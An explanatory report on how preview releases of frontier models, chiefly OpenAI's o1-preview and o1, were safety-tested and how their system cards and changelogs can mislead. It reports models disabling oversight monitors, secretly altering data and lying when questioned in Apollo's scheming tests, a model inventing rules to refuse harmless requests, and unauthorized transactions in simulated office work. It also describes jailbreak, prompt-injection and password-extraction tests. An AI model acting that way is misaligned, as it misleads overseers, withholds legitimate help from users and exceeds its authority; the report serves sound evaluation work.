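# Limited-feature previews of frontier AI models and what they show about safety

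## What a preview leaves out and how its safety is judged

A preview is a release of an AI model that its maker labels as early, experimental or beta. It has fewer features, is open to fewer users or comes with fewer promises than the finished product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all introduced frontier models, the most capable of their day, as previews. The maker normally runs safety tests before releasing the preview and publishes the results. Other firms then start building on the preview. Features missing at first, such as image input or access to outside software, may be added weeks or months later. By then, the published results may no longer describe the version people are using.

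### From trained weights to a finished product

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and a later phase called post-training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A snapshot is one fixed version of the weights, and a snapshot saved during training is also called a checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, so testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

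People use the model mainly through a chat product, such as ChatGPT or claude.ai, or through the application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send text to the model and get an answer back. AI companies call the outside firms that use the API "developers". A preview's published test results can mislead both developers, who rely on them to decide what they can safely build, and the company that trained the model, which chooses its safeguards partly based on them.

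A model's name does not always identify a fixed set of weights. OpenAI's documentation page *o1 Preview* lists a dated snapshot, o1-preview-2024-09-12, which developers could choose to keep behavior the same. Google, by contrast, changes the model behind its "latest" names with each new release, after two weeks' notice by email, so the same code can start using a different model.

General availability is the stage at which the company offers the model to all customers as a finished product. (Laws and company policies draw the line of "release" in their own ways.)

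### One shop assistant, several features

An online shoe shop might use a model through the API to run an assistant on its website. In the most limited preview, the shop can send the model only text in the customer's turn, so it has to put any instruction to discuss only shoes in the customer's message. The model then has little basis for distinguishing the shop's words from the customer's.

A system prompt solves this by giving the model standing instructions ahead of the user's messages, for example that it works for a shoe shop and must never promise a discount. OpenAI calls the part that outside developers write the developer message, and trains its models to put it above the user's messages and below OpenAI's own instructions. This gives developers more control, including those with bad intentions. In the system card for its model o1, OpenAI (2024) warned that custom developer messages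 could let developers get around the model's guardrails if they were not handled properly.

Tool use is the ability to call outside software, such as search, code execution or the shop's own functions. The assistant can now look up an order and issue a refund, so a mistake can cost the shop money rather than just produce a wrong sentence. Tools also bring in text that neither the shop nor the customer wrote. If the assistant reads product reviews, a stranger can post one containing instructions to send a customer's address somewhere. Instructions hidden in a web page, file or tool result to redirect the model are called a prompt injection. Computer use is a form of tool use in which the model operates a browser or desktop itself by reading the screen, clicking and typing. It exposes the model to a lot of third-party text.

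A multimodal model can take in or produce images, audio or video as well as text. With multimodal input, a customer can send a photograph of a shoe with a split sole, but can also spread a harmful request across a picture and a caption, neither of which looks harmful alone.

Safeguards are protections around the model, in addition to its training to refuse. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes several layers: trained refusals, classifiers that flag abuse, and detection after the fact. A classifier set too strictly might block the shoe shop's customer who asks how to kill the smell in a pair of trainers. Blocking a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

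### Fewer features, fewer users, or only a label

Companies use the word "preview" for three different situations. In one, the model lacks features. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, is the standard example. Google's *Gemini models* listed another in 2025, an audio preview that could call a developer's functions but not execute code or return answers in a fixed format for other software to read.

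Other previews have most of their features but few users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners and published its *System Card* (2026) that April. Others are full products with an early label. Google tells customers that a preview model "may be used for production", typically has billing enabled, may have tighter request limits, and will be withdrawn only after at least two weeks' notice. It reserves its stronger warning, that a model is typically unsuitable for production, for releases labelled "experimental".

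These situations leave different gaps in the evidence. If image input is missing, nobody outside the company can try it and the published tests can't cover it. If only vetted partners have access, they can test the features, but their experience may not reflect what the general public will attempt. If "preview" is only a label, the main worry is that the company will change the weights before removing it. A single release can have more than one of these gaps.

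### What a system card contains

A system card is the maker's published report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card, the name that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Cards vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared 100 of them and found most technical categories in more than 90 percent, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The comparison counted topics, so we can learn little from it about how good the tests were. The largest companies publish a lot. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages, with sections including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful requests, agents and alignment.

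Refusal tests are the most familiar part. Testers send the model a fixed set of requests, and an automatic grader scores the answers. OpenAI's o1 card used two scores from 0 to 1. "Not_unsafe" is the share of answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policy forbids. "Not_overrefuse" is the share of harmless requests the model complied with, such as one asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

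Neither score means much alone, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect 1 on not_unsafe. In OpenAI's tests on requests that combined text and images, its older model GPT-4o scored 0.99 on not_unsafe but 0.48 on not_overrefuse, so it refused about half of the harmless requests. On the standard text-only set, it scored 0.91 on not_overrefuse. The two sets contain different requests, so images may not explain the whole gap, but the text-only score was a poor guide to how often the model would refuse harmless requests that included images.

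OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* kept both scores. By the time of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main measure, taken on difficult conversations modeled on real use, was a "safe completion" rate that covers the model's actions as well as its words. Over-refusal had become a separate comparison. OpenAI cautions in that card that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. Comparing a preview with its successor therefore requires both models' results on the same version of the test.

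Jailbreak tests use prompts written to get around a model's refusals, called jailbreaks. Some tests replay known jailbreaks, and others use an attacker that reads each answer and adjusts. In its adaptive test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the attacker a limited number of attempts and counted the model as successful only if it resisted all of them. The number of attempts matters a lot. If a model resists 99 percent of single attempts and the attempts are independent, it will fail at least once in 15 tries about 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14).

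Prompt-injection tests plant instructions in the material that a model reads while it works. OpenAI calls these attacks "indirect" and uses "direct" for a user's attempt to override the system prompt. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted indirect attacks 99.79 percent of the time on average. But the security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on it across coding, computer use and other tools, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these tests can't be run on a preview without tools.

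Red teaming is more open-ended. People, sometimes with automated attackers, look for failures however they like. Anthropic reports that in ten sessions with Fable 5.1, testers broke a cyberattack into harmless-looking pieces and never showed the model the target. Four sessions produced a working attack, but only with the help of a second, weaker model, and the other six produced none. A fixed list of prompts would be unlikely to uncover this kind of attack.

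Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help with something like a biological weapon or a cyberattack, whether or not it would normally do so. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do by using tools, better prompts or extra training, which is called elicitation. For o1, OpenAI used hacking puzzles and gave the model a Linux system full of security tools, up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, and 12 attempts at each puzzle. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because more elicitation might reveal greater capabilities. Such results can affect whether a model is released. Under the rules in the o1 system card, OpenAI could deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or below once safeguards were in place.

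### What a changelog adds

A card mostly describes a model at one moment. A changelog is a dated list of what the company changed afterwards, and there are several kinds.

Some cards include corrections and additions made after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, corrected its health scores on September 22 after finding a misconfigured test, and a week later added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card one day after publishing it, and the changes included removing a quotation that had come from a different model. OpenAI also issues separate addenda, which its *Deployment safety* page lists beside the full cards.

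API changelogs record when a model or feature became available. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a new snapshot behind the name "chat-latest" under November 24, 2026. Google dates the general availability of two Gemini 3.8 voice models to September 15, 2026. OpenAI keeps a separate record for ChatGPT, the *Model Release Notes*, so a feature could have one date in ChatGPT and another in the API.

This kind of entry gives the date of the change. To learn whether anyone tested the change first, a reader has to compare that date with those of the cards and addenda. Ordinary documentation is a poor substitute because companies overwrite it. For example, OpenAI's page for o1-preview now lists function calling as supported but gives no date, so it doesn't show what the model could do at launch.

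### Four ways a preview can mislead

Nobody can test a feature that does not exist yet. Even if the preview's results are all correct, the shoe shop may have excellent refusal scores for text and no information about how the model would handle photographs.

The final model may also be a different snapshot from the preview. Companies often continue post-training after a preview, and a change meant to improve formatting could also affect refusals. Even within one system card, the tested setup can differ slightly from the released one. OpenAI noted in 2024 that exact figures for the model in production might vary with the final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. Anthropic tests the final snapshot unless it states otherwise, but its claude.ai results for Fable 5.1 come from a "near-final" system prompt. That gap is probably harmless, but a preview and a finished product released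 months apart could differ more.

Missing tools can make a model look less capable than it is. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, ran an early checkpoint of o1 on long computer tasks. With basic scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tasks and tools), o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the scaffolding slightly, for instance by having the system choose among six options at each step, o1 performed about as well as people with two hours per task. Even then, METR judged that around 70 percent of the remaining failures had likely spurious causes, such as incorrect tool use, and it did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. The maker has the most to lose from a misleading preview in this case, because if it rates a model's risk from tests with poor tools, it may choose safeguards that are too weak for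 the version with good ones.

Lastly, the safeguards or the users can change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one model in two forms. Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards that pass some questions to a less capable model, while Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps that arrangement, so the split looks more like a standing policy than a step toward general availability.

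A system prompt can make a large difference too. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on the API with no system prompt and on claude.ai with one that included safety instructions, leaving out its other production safeguards in both cases:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful single requests: harmless answers | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless single requests: refusals | 0% | 0.34% |
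| Child safety, long conversations: appropriate throughout | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversations: appropriate throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

A firm that builds on the API without adding its own safety instructions gets results similar to those in the left-hand column, so Anthropic encourages developers to write such instructions.

The error can therefore run in either direction. Someone who knew only the API results would think Fable 5.1 riskier than claude.ai users find it, and someone who knew only the claude.ai results would expect too much of the API. The Astra card contains a similar comparison, in simulated office work, with and without a standing instruction about when to ask the user for approval. Without the instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0 percent of the relevant tests; with it, 7.4 percent. A preview of Sol that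 lacked system prompts would have looked far more dangerous than the product with its default settings. For Astra the instruction mattered much less: the overall rate of unwanted outcomes went from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. Adding tools will more often push the other way, since the model can do more and strangers have more places to hide instructions. The direction and size of the error are hard to guess in advance, so each release needs checking against its own record, with the same five questions:

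1. What was missing from the preview?
2. What did the company test, and with which tools and safeguards in place?
3. When did the missing feature, or the wider group of users, arrive?
4. Did the company test the feature before switching it on? (If the public record has no such test, that doesn't prove that nobody ran one.)
5. Was the version that the company tested the version that it released?

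## OpenAI's o1-preview and o1

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 as an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The finished model came out in December, first in ChatGPT and twelve days later in the API. OpenAI published a system card for each model. Both models are now obsolete, but the cards include many of the same tests, so readers can closely compare the limited preview with its successor.

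### Three releases in three months

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers in the API's highest usage tier (OpenAI, 2024, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*). The model accepted only text. ChatGPT users could not browse the web with it or upload files and images. Developers could not use function calling, system messages or streaming, which sends an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. OpenAI said it expected to add browsing and uploads later. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's documentation directed developers who needed images or function calling to GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time.

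Some developers learned of the limits from error messages. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O1 models do not support 'system' role in chat completion?*, one developer reported that the new models rejected the system prompt in existing code. Another called the preview "fundamentally broken as an API". Others suggested relabeling the system prompt as a user message, which removes the error but mixes the developer's rules with the user's words. A developer who tested how well the rules held up in this arrangement would learn little about a later model with a separate place for them.

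The preview later gained streaming. A second forum thread, *OpenAI o1 streaming now available + API access for tiers 1–5*, includes the error messages developers still got when they tried to use system messages or tools.

OpenAI released o1 in ChatGPT on December 5, with image input and a new system card. On December 17, OpenAI (2024) announced the API version in *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers*. This snapshot, o1-2024-12-17, had function calling, developer messages, image input and structured outputs, which are answers in a fixed format that other software can read. OpenAI noted in that day's changelog that o1-preview still supported neither system nor developer messages. The company had added the missing features to a new model and left the old one largely unchanged. Any comparison between the two therefore mixes the effects of the features with those of three months of further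 training.

### The same text tests, before and after

Both cards are titled *OpenAI o1 System Card*. The September card covers the preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, while the December card gives results for the preview and o1 side by side. The preview's refusal scores match to the third decimal in both cards, so OpenAI probably reused the September scores.

The table below gives the two scores introduced earlier, not_unsafe for harmful requests and not_overrefuse for harmless ones, and two results from BBQ, a test of social bias. The toxic conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations. XSTest consists of harmless requests that sound harmful.

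| Test, text only (higher is better) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard harmful requests, not_unsafe | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| Standard harmless requests, not_overrefuse | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harder harmful requests, not_unsafe | 0.713 | 0.934 | 0.92 |
| Toxic conversations, not_unsafe | 0.945 | 0.971 | 0.98 |
| XSTest, not_overrefuse | 0.924 | 0.976 | 0.94 |
| Bias questions with a clear answer, accuracy | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
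| Bias questions without a clear answer, accuracy | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

The preview's refusal scores were a good guide to o1's. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others, always by less than four points. The largest change was on XSTest, where o1 refused 6 percent of the harmless requests and the preview refused 2.4 percent. OpenAI gave no margins of error, so differences of about a point may be noise.

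The jailbreak results are harder to interpret. StrongReject is an academic test that scores a model's resistance to the most effective tenth of known jailbreak techniques for each prompt. In its later web version of the December card, OpenAI gives GPT-4o 0.22, the preview 0.66 and o1 0.72. But in September, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 22 out of 100 and the preview 84 on one of its hardest jailbreak tests. The matching GPT-4o scores suggest that this was the same test. If so, one of the preview's two scores is wrong or comes from a different setup. The 0.72 for o1 is an improvement if 0.66 is the right comparison, but a clear decline if 0.84 is.

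The preview looked worse than the finished model most clearly on BBQ, a bias test. Some BBQ questions give too little information to answer, so the correct choice is "Unknown". GPT-4o chose it 97 percent of the time, the preview 63 percent and o1 96 percent. In September, OpenAI argued that the low score did not necessarily mean the preview stereotyped more than GPT-4o. When the preview picked a person, it chose the stereotyped option 63 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for GPT-4o.

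This is true, but it leaves out that the preview picked someone much more often, on 37 percent of these questions. It therefore gave a stereotyped answer on about 23 percent of them (0.37 × 0.63), compared with about 3 percent for GPT-4o (0.03 × 0.94) and about 4 percent for o1 (0.04 × 0.95). A firm that wanted to use the preview for something like sorting job applications had good reason to worry, but most of that reason was gone by December. OpenAI had trained the model further by then, and the preview's missing features don't explain the change.

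Apollo Research, an organization that looks for deceptive behavior in AI systems, tested how often o1-preview and o1 schemed, meaning that they secretly pursued a goal that conflicted with what their developer or user wanted. Apollo gave the models a goal with strong instructions to pursue it, then let them discover the conflict. The rates OpenAI published are similar for the two models. The preview tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 4 percent of cases and o1 in 5 percent, and the preview secretly altered data in 26 percent and o1 in 19 percent.

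Apollo then questioned the models that had switched off monitoring or altered data. When asked about the monitoring, the preview never lied, while o1 lied 98 percent of the time. When asked about the data, the preview lied in 71 percent of cases and o1 in 99 percent. The monitoring comparison probably rests on a handful of runs, since the models rarely switched it off, and Apollo built its scenarios to provoke scheming. Still, someone who had read only the preview's results would have expected o1 to admit its actions more often than it did.

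### Whose deception?

OpenAI also looked for deception in more ordinary use. It had GPT-4o read the model's answers and the reasoning behind them, and flag any answer in which the model knowingly gave false information or left out something important. In September, OpenAI reported that this monitor had flagged 811 of 102,443 preview responses, or 0.79 percent. In December, it reported 180 flags out of 102,443, or 0.17 percent, which it attributed to o1. Deception thus appeared to fall by more than three quarters between the preview and the finished model.

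But the December card also says that the monitor read the preview's answers ("o1-preview completions"), and the total is the same as in September, although the categories changed. In September most of the flags were for hallucinations, where the model made things up, and 389 of these looked intentional. In December the largest group was "hallucinated policies", 91 cases in which the model invented a rule and withheld information because of it. In one example, it refused to write a study plan for a university application because it had decided this would be cheating.

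This has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may have run the same prompts through o1 and forgotten to update the sentence about the preview, or it may have re-sorted the preview's old answers using a stricter definition of deception. The web card has the same wording, so OpenAI did not clear this up when it revised the text. Taken literally, the December figures describe the preview, so they are not evidence that o1 was more honest.

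OpenAI was more open about reusing preview results for another component, the separate model that summarized o1's reasoning for ChatGPT users. That model had not changed since September. In 0.06 percent of cases in the earlier test, the summary contained forbidden content that the answer did not. OpenAI treated this result as indicative for o1 too. Reusing it seems reasonable, because the test covered text and OpenAI did not generate summaries for requests with images at launch.

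### Image requests

Image refusals are the simplest example of behavior that OpenAI could not test until it added a feature, because o1-preview could not take images. GPT-4o scored 0.99 on harmful requests that combined text and a picture but only 0.48 on harmless ones, while o1 scored 0.96 on both.

Out of 1,000 harmful image requests like those in the test, GPT-4o would answer about 10 unsafely and o1 about 40. Out of 1,000 harmless ones, GPT-4o would refuse about 520 and o1 about 40. Most firms would probably prefer o1, but it may just have been less cautious, rather than better at telling the two kinds of request apart. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to see how many harmless requests o1 would refuse if OpenAI tuned it to match GPT-4o's score of 0.99 on the harmful ones, but the system card doesn't include that result.

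The image test was also narrow. OpenAI's breakdown of the not_unsafe scores covers only sexual exploitation (0.969 for o1), instructions for self-harm (0.951) and intent to self-harm (0.972), with nothing on hate or weapons. Gray Swan added some evidence on violence by inviting people to attack o1 in an online contest. Against o1, 5 percent of harmful submissions with an image and 6 percent of text-only ones succeeded, compared with 4 and about 3.5 percent against GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed o1's higher rates on violence and self-harm to its longer, more detailed answers once an attack had succeeded.

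A simple calculation shows how much a missing feature can matter to someone relying on the preview's card. On the standard text test, the preview answered 0.5 percent of harmful requests unsafely (1 − 0.995). On the image test, o1 answered about 4 percent unsafely (1 − 0.96). Suppose that a firm builds on the preview, later adds images, and finds that a fifth of the harmful requests it receives now include one:

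0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 0.4% + 0.8% = 1.2%

Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 12 succeed, which is 2.4 times the 5 the firm would have expected from the preview's card. Eight of the 12 come from the 200 requests with images.

This depends on three assumptions. The first is that the firm's harmful requests resemble OpenAI's test prompts, which is doubtful for a shoe shop. The second is that the text failure rate stays the same in the new model. o1 did slightly better, with a rounded score of 1.00, and with zero text failures the total would be 0.8 percent. The third is that the share of images stays at a fifth. People trying to misuse a model tend to use whatever works, and if they sent only images the rate would be 4 percent.

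The choice of text test matters even more. The preview failed 6.6 percent of the time on OpenAI's harder set of text requests. Using that figure, the same mix gives an average failure rate of 6.1 percent, so adding images appears to make the product slightly safer. The text and image sets that OpenAI calls standard are the closest match, but they contain different requests, and nobody has shown that they are equally difficult. The 1.2 percent is best read as an illustration of how an average changes when a new kind of input has a different failure rate.

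### Teaching o1 whom to obey

A developer could also use developer messages to try to make the model break its safety rules. In response, OpenAI collected examples of conflicts between system messages (OpenAI's own), developer messages and user messages, and trained o1 to prioritize them in that order, which it calls an Instruction Hierarchy.

OpenAI tested this in three ways. The first set of tests gave the model two conflicting instructions. In the second, the model was a math tutor told not to give away the answer, and a user tried to trick it into doing so. In the third, a system message told the model not to produce a certain phrase, such as "access granted", or not to reveal a password, and a later message was designed to elicit the phrase or password. The scores are the share of cases in which the model obeyed the higher-ranking instruction.

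| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer against user | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| System against developer | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| System against user | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Math tutor, orders in the system message | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Math tutor, orders in the developer message | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Forbidden phrase, attack by the user | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Forbidden phrase, attack by the developer | 0.82 | 0.70 |
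| Password, attack by the user | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Password, attack by the developer | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The training seems to have worked well in the tutor tests, which are also the closest to what the shoe shop needs, because a customer trying to talk the assistant into a discount is much like a student trying to get the answer out of a tutor. The gains were smaller in tests where the user's instructions simply conflicted with the developer's, and o1 still followed the user 22 percent of the time.

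o1 did worse than GPT-4o on only one test. When a developer message was written to elicit the forbidden phrase, o1 produced it 30 percent of the time and GPT-4o 18 percent. OpenAI had been worried about this situation, in which a developer overrides a higher-level rule. o1 did much better than GPT-4o on the password test, which counts against the explanation that training o1 to respect developers had made it too willing to follow them. OpenAI did not explain the result.

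All these tests measure whether the model follows the right instruction when little is at stake, not how often a hostile developer message gets o1 to produce something dangerous. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI was largely dodging this question, and that it was hard to know what a score of 0.80 for system messages against developer messages meant in practice. The complaint is fair, because the part of the card on developer messages gives no results for the natural test, which is to rerun the harmful requests with a developer message telling the model to comply.

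The hierarchy also had no level for text returned by a tool. Function calling arrived in the API on the same day as developer messages, and it brought the risk of prompt injection. OpenAI's testers gave o1 tools when they measured its hacking ability, and Apollo's scenarios ran on a Linux system, but neither exercise shows whether o1 would obey instructions that a third party had placed in a tool result.

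### Near-final, final and newer

After the December release, people disputed which version of o1 OpenAI had tested. Several results in the card looked odd for a finished model. o1 solved 46 percent of high-school, 13 percent of college and 13 percent of professional-level hacking puzzles, while the preview solved 50, 25 and 16 percent. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to the preview following instructions better. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, OpenAI reported 40.9 percent for o1 and 41.3 percent for the preview.

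An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained online that some of the benchmarks had not been run on the release version, and that the tests for dangerous capabilities in particular had used an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. "The actual o1 is better than the preview in every meaningful way," he wrote. He added that these tests were meant more to certify that a model was not dangerous than to show off what it could do.

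Mowshowitz thought this made things worse. A company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs an upper limit on what the model can do, but testing a weaker checkpoint gives a lower limit. That may be good enough if the aim is to avoid overstating the model's abilities. He sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the released model, but more than two days later he had received no substantive answer.

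On December 19, OpenAI added a section called "Scope of testing" to the web version of the o1 system card. According to the section, OpenAI ran the safety evaluations (including the refusal, jailbreak and bias tests), the multilingual tests and the tests of the model's reasoning on the version released on December 5. The external red teaming and the tests under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, used a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI said that later training had incrementally improved how the model followed formats and instructions, and that it had judged the earlier results still applied.

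The PDF dated December 5 lacks this section. In it, OpenAI does state before the dangerous-capability results that the tested model was "near-final", and mentions that METR had worked with an earlier checkpoint. So OpenAI had disclosed part of the problem from the start, but a reader could easily have missed it in a document where OpenAI called every tested version "o1".

The clarification also shows that Mowshowitz overstated his case. He believed that the refusal and jailbreak tests had used the wrong version too, but OpenAI said it ran those on the released one. His central objection stands, because OpenAI used a different checkpoint for the tests that decided whether it could release o1. The later changes were to instruction-following, and OpenAI had blamed poor instruction-following for o1's low hacking scores. It's hard to see why improving it would leave those scores unaffected.

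OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated o1 medium risk overall, the same as o1-preview, with low ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy. Mowshowitz suspected that the true rating might be medium in more areas, but said he would be surprised by a high one. Medium ratings in those areas would not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI's rules allowed it to release medium-risk models.

The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) also tested a pre-deployment version of o1 and warned that tests of an updated version might give different results.

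### The snapshot that developers received

The December 17 API version used a third set of weights. OpenAI called it "a new post-trained version" of the model in ChatGPT and said it improved the model's behavior based on feedback while "maintaining the frontier capabilities" described in the system card. OpenAI planned to move ChatGPT to the same version soon. A footnote in the web version of the card said that the card did not cover this model.

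The new test results in the announcement all measured ability. The new snapshot scored 79.2 percent on AIME 2024, a math competition, compared with 42.0 percent for the preview. It scored 77.3 percent on a test of reasoning about images and 73.5 percent on a simulation of retail customer service that required using tools. The announcement gave no refusal, jailbreak or instruction-hierarchy scores, though OpenAI may have run such tests. Safety figures for this snapshot might also appear in later cards, where OpenAI uses older models for comparison. In its January 2025 card for the smaller o3-mini, for example, OpenAI notes that comparison figures for models still in service come from their latest versions. That card was not yet available to a developer who switched on December 17.

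The results on SWE-bench Verified bear on whether the old tests still applied. OpenAI had used this benchmark, among other tests, in the card to judge how well o1 could act on its own. The near-final checkpoint had scored 40.9 percent, and the new snapshot scored 48.9 percent. OpenAI gave the same 41.3 percent for the preview in both documents, so the setups were probably comparable, although it may have changed something about how it tested o1. The eight-point gain suggests that "incremental" training after the tests could noticeably change a result that OpenAI had used to rate the model's risk, though it is no reason to think that o1 had become dangerous.

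The record therefore looks different for each feature:

| Feature | Available from | Published safety tests | Version tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images in ChatGPT | December 5 | Refusals; Gray Swan's contest | Released version for refusals, near-final for the contest |
| Images in the API | December 17 | The same | Older than the API snapshot |
| Developer messages | December 17 | The nine tests of conflicting instructions | OpenAI did not specify, but older than the API snapshot |
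| Function calling | December 17 | None in the card for instructions hidden in tool results | None |

OpenAI was clearer about versions in the o3-mini card, which listed a near-final and a launched checkpoint from the start. OpenAI used the near-final checkpoint only for red teaming and two persuasion tests that involved people. All other results came from the launched model.

### METR's failures that were not the model's fault

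METR's evaluation had another problem, which would have existed even with the right checkpoint. About 70 percent of o1's failures on METR's long computer tasks looked spurious, even after METR had adapted the scaffolding.

Spurious failures leave a lot of room for error in a model's score. Suppose, for illustration, that a model succeeds at half of its tasks and that 70 percent of its failures are spurious. If better tools turned all of those spurious failures into successes, its score would rise from 50 to 85 percent (0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5). If only half of them became successes, it would rise to 67.5 percent. Some of those tasks would surely still fail for other reasons, so 85 percent is a ceiling, but the model's true ability could lie almost anywhere between 50 and 85 percent.

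METR declined to treat its result as a good upper bound on o1's capabilities. A small amount of work on the scaffolding had already improved the result significantly, and o1 had solved a reasoning task that no public model had solved in METR's tests. The task required working out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by experimenting. METR's test of o1-preview had left much the same uncertainty. It found that the preview did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not say confidently how capable the preview might be.

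The missing features are a plausible reason for some of METR's spurious failures. Outside testers had to get the models to use tools before OpenAI had released function calling for them, and OpenAI could have helped by telling METR which tool formats it had used in training. Calling a tool mostly means writing a request in the right format, and OpenAI improved o1's format-following after the near-final checkpoint. Some of the failures might therefore have disappeared in the version that developers received two weeks later, though nobody seems to have published a direct comparison.

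Testers should therefore be wary of concluding that a model without tools cannot act on its own. Apollo's scheming tests got far more attention than METR's result, but Mowshowitz considered METR's result more important because he expected such errors to make testers systematically underestimate new models.

### What became of the models

OpenAI told developers on April 28, 2025 that it would withdraw o1-preview, and shut it down on July 28, ten and a half months after its release, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. The December 17 snapshot of o1 stayed available much longer. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would retire the snapshot on October 23, and by November it had removed o1 from the list of upcoming shutdowns.

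OpenAI recommended o3, a newer model, as the replacement for o1-preview. A firm that stayed on the preview until the end and took this advice never used o1, so even a perfect comparison of the o1-preview and o1 cards would not have covered its switch. In its current guidance, OpenAI warns that it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It tells developers to run typical requests through both the old and new models before they switch, and suggests comparing outputs, response times and cost.

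## Experiments on the same model with and without a feature

The comparison of o1-preview and o1 couldn't separate the effects of features from those of further training. Researchers can separate them by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing only its setup, for example by adding a system prompt, connecting tools, or moving a request from text into a picture. In most of these experiments, a model with tools or images refused fewer harmful requests than the same model in plain chat. The drop in refusal rate ranged from almost nothing to 84 percentage points, and in a few experiments the feature made the model safer.

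### System prompts

A system prompt can make a model refuse more harmful requests either by helping it tell them apart from harmless ones or by making it more likely to refuse any request. To find out which happens, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt. One kind asked for direct answers where possible, and another stressed refusing dangerous requests. Ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 850 requests under each prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 because of the cost.

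The analysis uses two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell signal from noise. H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1.

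d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. The prompts mostly changed c, which averaged 0.553 under the "answer" prompts and 0.302 under the "refuse" prompts. It was lower under the "refuse" prompts in all 13 models, while changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. With d′ at 2.4, roughly the average, this change in c would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74 to 82 percent and of harmless ones from 4.0 to 6.7 percent. A shoe shop that adds a strict system prompt should therefore expect the model to refuse more requests from honest customers too.

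These results are somewhat noisy. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the answers, and a person who checked 105 of them agreed with the final labels on only 69 percent. The main analysis also compares prompts with one another rather than with a no-prompt baseline.

Studies that test the same model with and without a system prompt find that the prompt can either reduce or increase unwanted behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes failures in which models apply habits from their training data in the wrong situations. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to Claude models greatly reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports the opposite effect in image generators that use a language model to interpret the user's request. Their default system prompts introduced gender and other demographic terms that the user had not mentioned,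 and removing the prompts sharply reduced such terms.

In pilot runs for *RefusalBench* (2026), models differed more from one another on harmless biology questions when they had no system prompt. The benchmark therefore uses one fixed prompt for all 19 models. This makes the models easier to compare but hides some of the variation that users would encounter in a preview without system prompts.

A model's behavior also depends on whether instructions are in the system prompt or in the user's message, where some o1-preview developers had to put them. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that models good at following instructions in a user message were not always good at following them in a system prompt. *Position is Power* (2025) found that six commercial models showed more bias when demographic details were in the system prompt than when they were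 in the user's message, and that the gap was wider for larger models.

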